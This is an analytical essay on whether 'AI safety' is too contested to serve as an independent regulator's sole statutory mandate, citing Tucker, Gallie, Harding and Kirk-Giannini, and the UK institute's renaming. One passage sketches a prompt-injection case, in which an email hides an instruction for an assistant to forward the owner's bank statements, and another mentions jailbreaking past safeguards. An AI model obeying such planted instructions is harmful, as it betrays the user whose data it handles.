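# Whether "AI safety" is too contested to be a regulator's single statutory objective

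## Why a regulator's objective should be clear, and what makes a concept contested

A statutory objective, or mandate, is the goal that a law sets for a regulator. Legislators, courts and the public judge the regulator against it. Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence would create an expert body with a single mandate, to keep advanced AI safe. Supporters see this as one task, but critics reply that "safety" covers several, and that a law that gives "safety" as the only objective leaves unelected officials to choose among them.

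Suppose a legislature creates such a body and gives it one duty, to "ensure AI is safe". A company wants to release a new model, and two officials accept the same test results. The model gives sound medical advice to people who cannot easily see a doctor, and it offers no real help to anyone trying to build a weapon. But in a small share of long conversations it encourages users who are losing touch with reality, and a few of those users will probably come to harm. One official would clear the model because she thinks her job is to prevent disasters and she expects none. Her colleague would block it because people will get hurt and the duty is to ensure safety. Neither has misread the evidence or given in to the company. Nothing in the statute shows that either is wrong, so in practice the more senior official decides what the law means.

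Officials interpret statutes every day, and much of this interpretation is harmless. Whether it is harmless here depends on why democracies delegate decisions to regulators.

### Why legislatures delegate

A legislature delegates when it hands decisions to another body. An independent agency is a public body that elected politicians do not direct from day to day. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* describes such an agency, in central banking terms, as having independence over its instruments but not its goals.

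An inflation target is a simple example of a clear objective, because anyone can compare the published inflation rate with the target. A government that controls interest rates may promise low inflation, then cut rates before an election to raise employment and spending briefly. Workers and firms expect this and build higher inflation into wages and prices, so the country gets the inflation without a lasting gain. Economists call this a time-consistency problem: people don't believe the promise because the government will later have a reason to break it. The usual remedy is for the legislature to set the inflation target and give control of interest rates to unelected officials whose professional reputations depend on meeting it.

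Paul Tucker, who spent thirty years at the Bank of England, built a general theory of delegation on this case. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) argues that expertise, the justification most people would give first, is necessary but does not explain why the expert should have the last word, since an expert body could publish its advice and leave the decision to a politician. Credible commitment can explain it, because some policies work only if people trust the government to stick to them, and officials who do not compete for votes are better able to do so.

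The common argument for an expert AI regulator is that the technology is difficult and moves fast. By Tucker's reasoning, that is an argument for good advisers. An argument for independence would need to show that ministers cannot keep their own promises, for instance that they would pledge to hold back dangerous models and then relent when a favoured national company fell behind its rivals. That seems plausible, but it needs its own evidence.

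Even the simple case has critics. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told Tucker in 2017 that central bank independence had rested on monetary policy having little political content, and that it needed to be reconsidered in a world of too little inflation. Tucker answered that the commitment problem is wider than a bias towards inflation. He argued that elected politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008, because low interest rates anger voters with savings.

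### Tucker's tests

Tucker separates the question of whether to delegate from the question of how. A legislature should entrust a policy to an independent agency, he argues, only after wide public debate and only if all of these hold:

- The legislature can specify the goal.
- Society's preferences about it are reasonably stable, and a major social cost is at stake.
- Elected politicians would find it hard to commit credibly to a settled policy.
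- There is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and experts outside the agency can assess them.
- The agency will not have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses, or shift political power from one group to another.
- The legislature has the capacity to oversee the agency and, separately, to judge whether the policy is working.
- The society can give officials enough esteem to make them care about achieving the goal.

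His "design precepts" then cover how to write the law. Outsiders must be able to monitor the objective, and legislators and the public must be able to understand it. If there are several objectives, the legislature must rank them strictly, so that a lower one counts only once the agency has met the higher one. A committee of equal members should decide by vote, and the agency should publish the principles that will guide its discretion.

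Tucker's case for insulating officials depends on the public being able to monitor them. It assumes that officials want to protect their reputations, and in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* he asks how anyone could harness that motive if the public did not know what the officials had promised. He raised the same concern about Ofcom, the British communications regulator, when ministers planned to let it police harmful content on social media. Ofcom's main duties are to further the interests of citizens in communications and of consumers in the relevant markets. Tucker called these duties "vague to the point of being vacuous" in Prospect's *Can it be right that Ofcom is so very powerful?* (2020).

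The demand to rank objectives arises for a similar reason. The US Congress told the Federal Housing Finance Agency to extend home ownership, limit financial risk and protect the stability of the financial system. These goals conflict, and choosing between them makes some people richer and others poorer. The American Interest observed in a review of Tucker's book that Congress had only passed the underlying conflict on to the agency.

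Under the theory, legislatures also should not delegate big value choices to independent agencies. Nearly every part of government has trouble keeping promises, so if that were enough to justify delegation, a legislature could hand over almost everything, including taxation. Tucker thinks citizens would refuse, because they expect elected people to decide questions of basic values and distribution. He contrasts monetary policy, where nobody seriously campaigns for high and volatile inflation, with environmental policy, where opinion is fractured.

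The closest financial parallel to an AI safety mandate is the Federal Reserve's duty to keep the banking system resilient. Money and Banking rates this duty as much harder to monitor than the duty on prices, partly because the law gives no measure of how resilient the system should be and partly because the relevant information belongs to individual banks. Tucker suggests that the legislature state the maximum number of crises on the scale of 2008 that it expects over a given period. A safety goal can therefore in principle become a standard, but somebody has to choose the number, and Tucker wants elected politicians to set or at least approve it.

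### Vague words, uncertain facts and different values

A mandate can leave officials without an answer for three quite separate reasons, and arguments about AI safety often run them together.

Vague wording is one source of disputes about what a law means. In the English case of Garner v Burr (1951), a man had fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and pulled it along a road behind a tractor. The law made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on a road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle under the Act. Everyone involved spoke English and agreed on the facts, but they fell into dispute over whether the word "vehicle" covered the coop. Parliament could have prevented this by defining "vehicle" to include anything on wheels that a motor vehicle pulls. Legislatures sometimes choose vague words on purpose, however. The Stanford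 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* compares a speed limit, which is precise, with a rule against careless driving, which has to cover behaviour too varied for any single measurement.

Another source of disagreement is uncertainty about facts. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, describes two stereotyped camps, one concerned with the social harms of AI and the other with losing control of it. It says they disagree partly because one camp expects AI agents that nobody can control to emerge eventually, while the other considers this a negligible prospect for the foreseeable future. Evidence can narrow such disagreements, and the paper recommends testing the disputed claims wherever possible. This is work for experts, and a regulator with good laboratories would do it better than a parliament.

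The remaining source of trouble is disagreement about values. Bristow and colleagues found that the camps would still differ if they agreed on every probability. Some researchers want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while others give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. The two officials in the opening example disagree about values in this way. They accept the same test results, and a third round of testing would not resolve their disagreement.

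The three cannot be fully separated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, even applying the word "vehicle" in Garner v Burr required a value judgement, because the courts had to weigh Parliament's purpose of protecting roads against the principle that nobody should be punished under an unclear law. "Safety" is therefore not unique in requiring value judgements, but it leaves larger ones to the regulator. In Garner, Parliament had already decided to protect road surfaces and ban metal tyres, and the judges had to decide whether one unusual object counted as a vehicle. An agency with a bare duty to ensure safety has to decide what it is protecting in the first place. Tucker's test forbids *big* choices about values, and it would be unworkable if it forbade small ones. He admits that no neat line divides politics from administration, and that only politics can determine what counts as political.

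### Contested concepts

W. B. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, are essentially contested, meaning that people dispute their proper use endlessly and can sustain those disputes with respectable arguments.

His model is an imaginary sport similar to skittles. Each team bowls in its own style, relying mainly on speed, direction or spin. There are no points or referees, and "the champions" means the team that has played the game best. Every team's supporters sincerely call their own side the champions. They know that the others disagree and can see what the others admire, but there is no general principle for ranking a superb fast team against a superb accurate one.

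Gallie drew several conditions from the example. The concept must express approval of an achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which different people can reasonably rank differently in importance. It must also be open, so that new circumstances can change what counts as doing it well. Each party must use the word knowing that others contest that use.

Waldron, in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, distinguishes essential contest from ordinary vagueness. Vagueness leads to disagreement about borderline cases, such as a shade between blue and green, while essential contest extends to the core of a concept. People who disagree about democracy, for example, may disagree about whether the United States is a good example of one, as well as about doubtful cases. Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Waldron calls the thing in dispute the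 *concept* and each rival account of it a *conception*. Bristow and colleagues take the same distinction from John Rawls and apply it to AI safety. They argue that the concept is broad enough for nearly everyone to accept, but that people disagree over conceptions of it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) sets out some of these conceptions. One defines AI safety as the effort to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems. Others confine it to catastrophic risks from future systems or treat it as a branch of safety engineering.

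Gallie's label "essentially contested" is easy to misuse. Waldron searched American law reviews and found writers applying it to more than forty concepts, including bankruptcy, motherhood and harm, which is central to safety regulation. Most seemed to mean only that people argue about the concept a lot. Gallie distinguished contested concepts from confused ones, where one word covers two different goals and should be replaced by two words. A concept is essentially contested only if the rivals look back to a common model whose authority they all accept, and their rivalry plausibly helps to sustain or improve what that model achieved. Waldron (2021), in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*, therefore doesn't treat the label as a criticism, since argument between rival conceptions can deepen everyone's understanding of the ideal.

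"AI safety" meets the earlier conditions fairly well, but it is more doubtful that the two camps share a common model. Bristow and colleagues trace one camp to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and the other to mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory. The term therefore seems, at least partly, to cover two different goals. If so, a legislature could give each goal its own mandate, which it could not do if the dispute were over a single ideal.

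AI safety is a contested concept in the sense that people share a rough idea of it but apply it differently because their values differ. That is enough for the case against a bare safety mandate, which does not need Gallie's full theory. Waldron's positive view of contest does not carry over to a regulator. Rival conceptions may well improve a public debate, but in a mandate they let an agency defend almost any decision by choosing the conception that suits it, and then nobody can show that it has failed.

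### The argument under test

A regulator told to keep AI safe has to make four choices. It must first decide whether only deaths count as harms, or also discrimination, fraud and damage to mental health. Second, it must decide which sources of harm to cover. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of *unintended* harm in settings without an adversary, and a regulator that adopted this definition would not be responsible for stopping a criminal who plans an attack using a model that works as intended. The regulator must also decide how severe a harm must be before it acts, and how much risk to accept for what benefit, which is the question raised by the medical advice in the opening example.

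With these in view, the argument against a single safety mandate runs as follows.

1. A legislature should give a goal to an independent agency only if outsiders can monitor progress towards it and the agency need not make big choices about values or distribution.
2. "Keep AI safe" is not such a goal until someone has decided which harms count, from what source, how severe they must be, and how much risk is worth what benefit.
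3. Those decisions are big choices of value. Facts inform them but cannot settle them, and people's preferences about them are neither shared nor stable.
4. No statute can settle enough of them in advance to leave the agency with mainly technical work.
5. Therefore a legislature should not make "keep AI safe" the single statutory objective of an independent agency.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 2 is hard to deny, but the others are open to challenge. Premise 1 rests on Tucker's tests, which are demanding. The American Interest notes that perhaps few agencies satisfy them, and that Tucker offers them as best practice and concedes that legislatures almost never specify goals as clearly as he asks. Failing the tests therefore counts seriously against a mandate but does not rule it out. Premise 3 would weaken if people who disagree about safety in general agreed about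 some part of it, such as preventing mass deaths.

The argument probably depends most on premise 4. A legislature can enact one conception of a contested concept, with definitions and thresholds, without settling the philosophical dispute. If an independent agency's task could meet Tucker's tests but the statute falls short, he sees a legitimacy problem that the legislature can fix. If the task could never meet them, he thinks the legislature cannot fix the problem, and he would keep the task under political control.

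The conclusion is limited because Tucker wrote his tests for bodies insulated from both the executive and the legislature. In 2018 he classified the Federal Reserve as such a body, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, as only partly insulated, because Congress votes on its budget every year. The Environmental Protection Agency answers to the president day to day, which gives its decisions some democratic legitimacy even though its duty on air pollution, to protect health with an "adequate margin of safety", is vague. A ministry for AI safety might therefore be acceptable where an independent agency with the same mandate would fail the tests, since voters could remove the government that made its value choices. But ministers would again be free to break their own promises when a powerful company or a coming election made that convenient.

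## Catastrophic harms and present-day harms as rival meanings of "AI safety"

A regulator whose only statutory objective was "AI safety" would first have to decide which harms count, and people have publicly disagreed about that for years. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, argued for a broad definition in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, shortly before she attended the British government's AI safety summit, which focused mainly on catastrophic risks. In the White House transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepts that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity itself. She then suggests that the threat is also existential for a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes,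 and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She concludes that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

Harris meant this as a definition. A White House background note (The American Presidency Project, 2023) lists "Defining AI Safety" first among the goals of the speech, in which she also announced a new US AI Safety Institute. She said governments must manage all of these dangers but did not say which should come first.

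Some prominent people rank catastrophic harms above present-day ones. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that extinction might not be far off and that no other issue would matter afterwards. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Rolling Stone that he thought smarter machines replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes both men to illustrate its claim that the field reserves the word "catastrophe" for some people's harms and calls other people's harms "bias".

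Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, wants one name for the project of stopping AI from killing everyone and another for the project of making banks' AI lend fairly. Alondra Nelson, who led the Biden White House's work on an AI bill of rights, replied in the same article that academics and company safety teams had always used "AI safety" broadly. She thinks the people who want a narrow meaning are the ones changing it.

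### The case for counting every harm

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend the broad meaning in *What Is AI Safety?*. Under what they call the Safety Conception, any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They expect many researchers to say they agree, but they find that the concept guiding researchers' work is narrower than the one researchers think they are using. Researchers often define the field by its emphasis on long-term or extreme risks, and treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal.

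One of its two rivals, the Catastrophic Conception, limits the field to preventing future disasters. The other, the Engineering Conception, counts only work that uses the tools of safety engineering to identify the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is and recommend measures to reduce the risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept would be best to have, judging each by whether it explains what unites the research that everyone already calls AI safety and whether it helps to reduce harm.

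They argue that the catastrophic definition fails to explain the field because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Methods for making a model robust against hostile inputs, or for understanding how it works internally, apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so a definition that puts the two in different fields makes their common cause harder to see. The engineering definition would exclude work that has long been central, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, because nobody does that work with engineering methods.

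For the second purpose, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The first community chooses which projects to fund and which experts to consult by how much harm each can help to prevent. The other two add a restriction, so they will sometimes pass over a project that would have prevented more harm. They also think the catastrophic definition has practical drawbacks. Two teams could run similar experiments, and only the team that presented its work as preparation for future systems would count as doing safety research. A company could also talk about distant disasters while resisting effective rules.

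In response to the worry that a broad field of AI safety would neglect catastrophes, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on preventing them would lose only its automatic priority. The field would still fund this work if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they doubt that it would prevent more.

This is a good argument about how to organise a research field, but it applies poorly to a regulator. The first community can only work as described if its members can compare harms, which means treating a wrongful arrest, a leaked medical record and a tiny chance of an epidemic as amounts of the same thing. Researchers can disagree about how to weigh these harms because different funders will back different projects, but a regulator has to clear or block a particular model, so it would have to choose one weighting. The philosophers also point out that safety research, as they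 define it, mostly takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that someone can measure it. A legislature that adopted their definition would still need to say which outcomes are harms.

### Concept creep

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) examines how the meaning of "safety" has changed, without defending a preferred definition. It borrows the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of words about harm. A word creeps vertically when people apply it to milder cases, and horizontally when they apply it to different kinds of cases. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional and repeated aggression by a more powerful child against a weaker one. People later applied the word to unintentional or one-time acts (vertical creep) and to behavior in offices and on the internet (horizontal creep).

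Fearnley and Habli take safety science, the discipline behind the industrial standards for cars and safety-related electronics, as their baseline for how the meaning of "safety" has changed in AI. In that field, a system is usually called safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and harm to health mostly means bodily injury or severe psychological damage. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites a similar definition from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Compared with this baseline, "safety" in AI has expanded horizontally to new kinds of harm, including existential risk and systemic injustices such as biased hiring and damage to democratic institutions, and vertically to less severe ones, such as anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on chatbots.

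Albergotti writes that for most of the past decade, only a small group of people worried about catastrophe used the phrase "AI safety", while Nelson remembers it being used broadly from the start. Engineers were using "safety" before either group, with a different meaning. If this is right, both camps have extended the word, and neither can settle the dispute by appealing to its original meaning.

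It is doubtful that existential risk is a new kind of harm, as Fearnley and Habli classify it. They do so partly because it includes the loss of human agency as well as death, but mass death is plainly a harm to human health. An epidemic started with a model's help would have a new cause, but safety science has always covered that harm. A catastrophic definition limited to death and destruction is therefore closer to engineers' usage than one that includes discrimination. It is not necessarily the right definition for a statute, because the engineers' list of harms reflected the machines they worked on, such as nuclear plant control systems, which could not reject thousands of job applicants.

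The baseline does not remove the value choices either, because someone must still judge which risks are acceptable. A company may present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety engineering to frontier AI, points out that someone must decide which types of hazard belong in safety cases if a regulator is to evaluate them.

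Fearnley and Habli see benefits and drawbacks in the expansion of "AI safety" and decline to say whether it is progress. The benefits are that developers who use a broad concept look for more ways a system can hurt people, and have to state which harms they considered and on whose behalf. The drawbacks are factional conflict and vagueness. After the 2023 summit, John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti asks readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions.

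His comparison separates whether something is a harm from whether a particular agency should deal with it, two questions that the argument over definitions tends to merge. Workplace discrimination is a serious harm, but it is not that agency's job. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting that Columbia University helped to organise, raises a similar puzzle about whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. Exhaust fumes kill people, but the US agency that regulates them is not the one that sets crash standards. A legislature can therefore leave present-day harms out of a safety mandate without denying that they are harms, provided somebody else has the duty and the power to deal with them.

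### The same word in two public documents

The disagreement already appears in official texts. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a set of non-binding principles, with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Blueprint's first principle is that people should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems. Wang reads this as the safety-science approach, which keeps risk below an acceptable level under a technology's normal operating conditions. SB 1047 addressed "critical harms", which Inside Global Tech summarises as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, and comparably grave harms. Wang concludes that a model could pass SB 1047's test and fail the Blueprint's, or follow the Blueprint and still cause a critical harm.

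The first half of that conclusion is clearly right. The White House's *Safe and Effective Systems*, which explains the principle, describes AI cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost the drivers their bonuses. Such cameras will not cause mass casualties. Its other examples include an inaccurate model for predicting sepsis in hospital patients, apps that make fake nude images, and a moderation system that silenced Black users who had quoted racist messages to criticise them.

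The second half is less secure. The White House asked developers to guard against foreseeable misuse as well as accidents, and a model that could help someone make a bioweapon would arguably fail that test. In practice, such a model could still pass, because the White House also told developers to concentrate on risks to people's "rights, opportunities, or access", and a team that did so might never test for weapons. Wang also says that the Blueprint's safety principle addresses discrimination, but the Blueprint has a separate principle for algorithmic discrimination. Even the Biden White House, which wanted a broad meaning of safety, did not rely on safety alone to cover every concern.

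Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that different communities can share loosely while each keeps its own interpretation. His example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used "safe" for matters ranging from civil rights and lost jobs to biosecurity. The vagueness helped people with different concerns support one document, and it caused little trouble because a president can assign each concern to a different department. A single regulator with a single objective can't do that, so it must decide which concerns take priority as soon as it sets its budget. Wang's own objection is that the vagueness can hide political trade-offs. For instance, restrictions on selling advanced chips to China become a "safety" measure, though rivalry with China may raise existential risk as much as reduce it.

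In a 2023 Science editorial, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", Alondra Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar asked who gets to decide what "AI safety" means. Fearnley and Habli quote a passage in which Nelson and Lazar write that without checks, people use digital technology to gain money and influence while rights, justice and democratic government suffer, and that making AI safe includes reducing those risks. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* describes the editorial as a case against a narrowly technical approach and for a "sociotechnical" one, which means studying an AI system together with the social systems around it.

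Where no binding law exists, AI companies choose what "AI safety" means. According to Silva, most of their published safety frameworks set limits for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but few set any for discrimination. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the model developer Cohere are exceptions. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) studied 75 safety documents from three chatbot companies and found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, their users and governments without making clear who is accountable. Critics of a vague mandate are right that it would let unelected officials choose which harms count, but unelected executives often make that choice now.

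A broader definition would not satisfy everyone on the present-harm side. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objects to framing the issue as safety at all, including Harris's version. He draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of the Truman administration, which promised to protect Black Americans from white mobs under a "right to safety", meaning freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence respectable. Reformers could ask for better police procedure, but they lost the language for opposing state violence itself, and the prison population grew. Chen fears that activists will likewise ask for audits of AI systems when their real objection is to constant surveillance and the weakening of workers.

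One historical analogy cannot show that this will happen. But even Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want the broadest definition proposed, concede that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and that accountability mainly serves justice for people who have already been harmed. Some of what the critics want therefore lies outside even a full-spectrum safety mandate.

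### Which harms should come first

The argument for putting catastrophes first starts with scale. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of helping someone to start an epidemic that kills 100 million people. The epidemic will almost certainly never happen, but the expected toll is still 10,000 deaths. An agency that counts every life equally should therefore work hard to prevent it. The argument also rests on irreversibility. A court can free the father in Harris's example and an insurer can restore the pensioner's cover, even if late and imperfectly, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Regulators also tend to learn from accidents, which they can't do if the first one causes extinction.

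A more practical argument is that the two kinds of work need different staff and provoke different political disputes. Albergotti doubts that the people who keep criminals from building bioweapons should also judge the ethnic diversity of generated images, and he worries that partisan fights over the images would damage the effort to prevent bioweapons.

On the other side, present-day harms are certain. Researchers have documented face-analysis systems that make more errors for some groups, and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. An official can count the victims, try a remedy and see whether it works. This matters for a mandate because Tucker's tests require that outsiders be able to monitor an agency's progress. If no catastrophe happens, outsiders can't tell whether the agency prevented one or the risk never existed.

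The other main argument against putting catastrophic risk first is fairness. Many present-day harms fall on people who already have less money or power, and asking them to wait while experts deal with a speculative danger adds to their burden. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this "deferred justice" when setting out the argument that existential risk is a distraction. It also presents an objection from engineers that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague to build into a model. A regulator would have the same trouble writing them into a rule.

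The calculation about epidemics is only as reliable as the probability it starts with. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, reports that well-known researchers' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). An official could therefore justify almost any priority by choosing whose estimate to use.

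### Values, probabilities or attention

That spread could also mean that the camps share their values and disagree about facts. If so, AI safety would not be contested in the way that causes problems for a mandate, because experts could settle the dispute as evidence came in. *Why They Disagree* (2025) offers some support for this. It mapped the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists about AI had made on a popular podcast, and concluded that their differences were mainly causal and predictive rather than moral. The survey of experts also offers some support, since those who knew least about safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe, which *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) presents as a gap in knowledge.

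Both studies, however, compare people who are worried about AI with people who are not, while the dispute over the meaning of safety is largely between people worried about different things. Bristow and colleagues thought that those camps would still differ if they agreed on every probability, and a hypothetical case shows why. Suppose everyone accepts that a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people, and that ten users will certainly die after following its advice. The expected number of deaths is ten either way, and the agency has the staff to deal with only one of the problems. Someone who goes by expected deaths will not mind which it chooses. Someone who most fears losses from which a society cannot recover will want it to work on the attack, and someone who thinks people in certain danger should be helped first will want it to work on the advice.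 If the ten deaths are replaced with 5,000 unfair refusals of health cover, even the person who goes by expected deaths can no longer compare the two problems.

Agreement on the facts would still settle much of the dispute. Few people would put fair lending first if everyone believed that extinction was likely within ten years, and nobody would fund a body to prevent extinction if everyone believed it was impossible. But there is a wide range of beliefs between those two, where priorities depend on values, and a regulator would probably have to work within that range.

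A third possibility is that the camps are really competing for attention and money. Yudkowsky suspects that researchers on bias broaden every term for anti-extinction work to kill that work, and the critics of existential risk have the opposite suspicion. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the two groups mostly work apart, with 83% of collaborations staying within safety or within ethics. But this does not show that either field is displacing the other. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same years. Safety papers rose from 34 a year (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 (6.4%). Ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed between 5% and 7%.

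Silva's other figures don't fit either side's account well. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, which supports the complaint that the field ignores present victims. But only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, about 1.3%, were mainly about control of AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most were about understanding, attacking or training models. The count probably understates the interest in catastrophe, because each paper was assigned one main topic based on its title and abstract, and many people who study the inner workings of models hope to prevent disasters that way. Silva also defined safety narrowly, so most work on social bias was classified as ethics from the start. The figures cover only conference papers, so they are weak evidence of how ministers spend their time.

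A government could settle a dispute that was only about attention by giving each kind of harm its own budget. A single mandate rules that out because it gives one staff one goal. Time spent on fraud then reduces the time left for bioweapons, so even people who disagreed only about attention would have to rank the two, which is a value choice.

### Harms that belong to both

Some people hope to avoid the choice by showing that the two kinds of harm are connected. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many supposed catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of political power after AI has undermined democratic processes, are larger versions of harms that researchers on present-day systems already study. The best-known version of the idea is "gradual disempowerment", in which people and institutions hand over more and more work and decisions to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, until humans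 permanently lose real influence over their economies and governments without anyone launching an attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* connects this worry to what voters already fear, including job losses and mass surveillance. It quotes Alex McCoy, a political organiser, who argues for starting from what people are "feeling right now". The article also reports safety advocates' long-standing fear that such issues would push extreme risks out of legislation.

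Some present-day harms are connected to catastrophic ones, and the connection helps most where one measure reduces both. Better control over a model's output, for example, limits both hate speech and bomb-making instructions. But many of these harms are unrelated, since unfair lending does not lead to extinction and bioterrorism does not depend on biased algorithms.

Gradual disempowerment is also hard to write into a regulator's mandate. A bill that defines catastrophe by casualties or dollars would miss it, because the process has no single event whose harm could be counted. A mandate broad enough to include it would require the regulator to distinguish an ordinary loss of jobs or privacy from a step towards a permanent loss of control. Nobody can yet measure that difference, so the regulator would have to judge it case by case and could describe almost any use of AI as the start of a catastrophe.

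## How the choice between security and ethics changes what a safety body does

If "safety" is too broad for a mandate, a legislature could pick a narrower word, and governments have lately favoured "security". Safety usually concerns unintended harm, security concerns deliberate attack or misuse, and ethics concerns fairness, rights and dignity. The choice matters partly because it affects whom a public body hires. With a model that reads X-rays, a safety engineer would check whether flaws in the images make it miss tumours. A security specialist would check whether an attacker could corrupt its training data or steal patient records, and an ethicist would ask whether it works worse for some groups of patients.

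*AI Safety vs. AI Security* defends the distinction between the two technical fields. It defines security as a system's resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, and uses the example of a message sent down a noisy line to show why accidents and attacks call for different tools. The sender can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, so that the receiver notices accidental corruption. But an attacker who rewrites the message can calculate a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to detect her changes.

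The distinction between safety and security fails when an attacker exploits an accidental flaw. Suppose an AI assistant tends to obey any instruction in the emails it reads. Nobody intended this, so it is a safety flaw. The same flaw becomes a security problem when a thief sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward the owner's bank statements. The paper accepts that this happens, and that a security breach can equally cause a safety failure, as when someone hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes. If separate agencies handled safety and security, each could reasonably say that the other should have fixed the assistant.

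Ordinary misuse fits even less well. If a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards and gets help with a weapon, the paper counts that as a security failure. If the model has no safeguards and answers, nobody has attacked it, so the case falls outside the definitions of both security and safety. The paper treats bias as a safety problem, giving the example of a medical system whose biases make it unsafe, but governments often treat bias as a matter of ethics. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* in February 2025 warned that a narrow, security-focused reading of safety might leave bias out.

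Governments also tend to use "security" to mean national security, which covers harms that matter enough to the state, whether or not an attacker is involved. A body with "security" in its name may therefore still do much of what the paper calls safety.

### The British institute

Two governments have renamed their AI safety institutes, which gives a rough test of how much the word "safety" matters. Britain's institute began work in November 2023 with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out plans for tests in four areas: abilities that would help criminals and attackers, effects on society, the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The institute was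 not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and took no responsibility for companies' release decisions.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

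These statements are hard to reconcile, and outsiders have interpreted the change in opposite ways. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) describes an institute that had lost several topics, and mentions a backlash from the fact-checking charity Full Fact. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes a broader mandate that covers both safety and security, although the 2023 plan already covered both. The table compares the tests planned in 2023 with the work described in two of the AI Security Institute's later publications, *Our Research Agenda* and *Navigating the uncharted*, the second of which covers risks from everyday use.

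| Kind of harm | Tests planned in 2023 | Work after the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of users | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes | Yes, as emotional dependence on AI |
| Fraud and other crime | Mainly cybercrime | Yes, with a dedicated team |
| Instability in financial markets | No | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not a focus |

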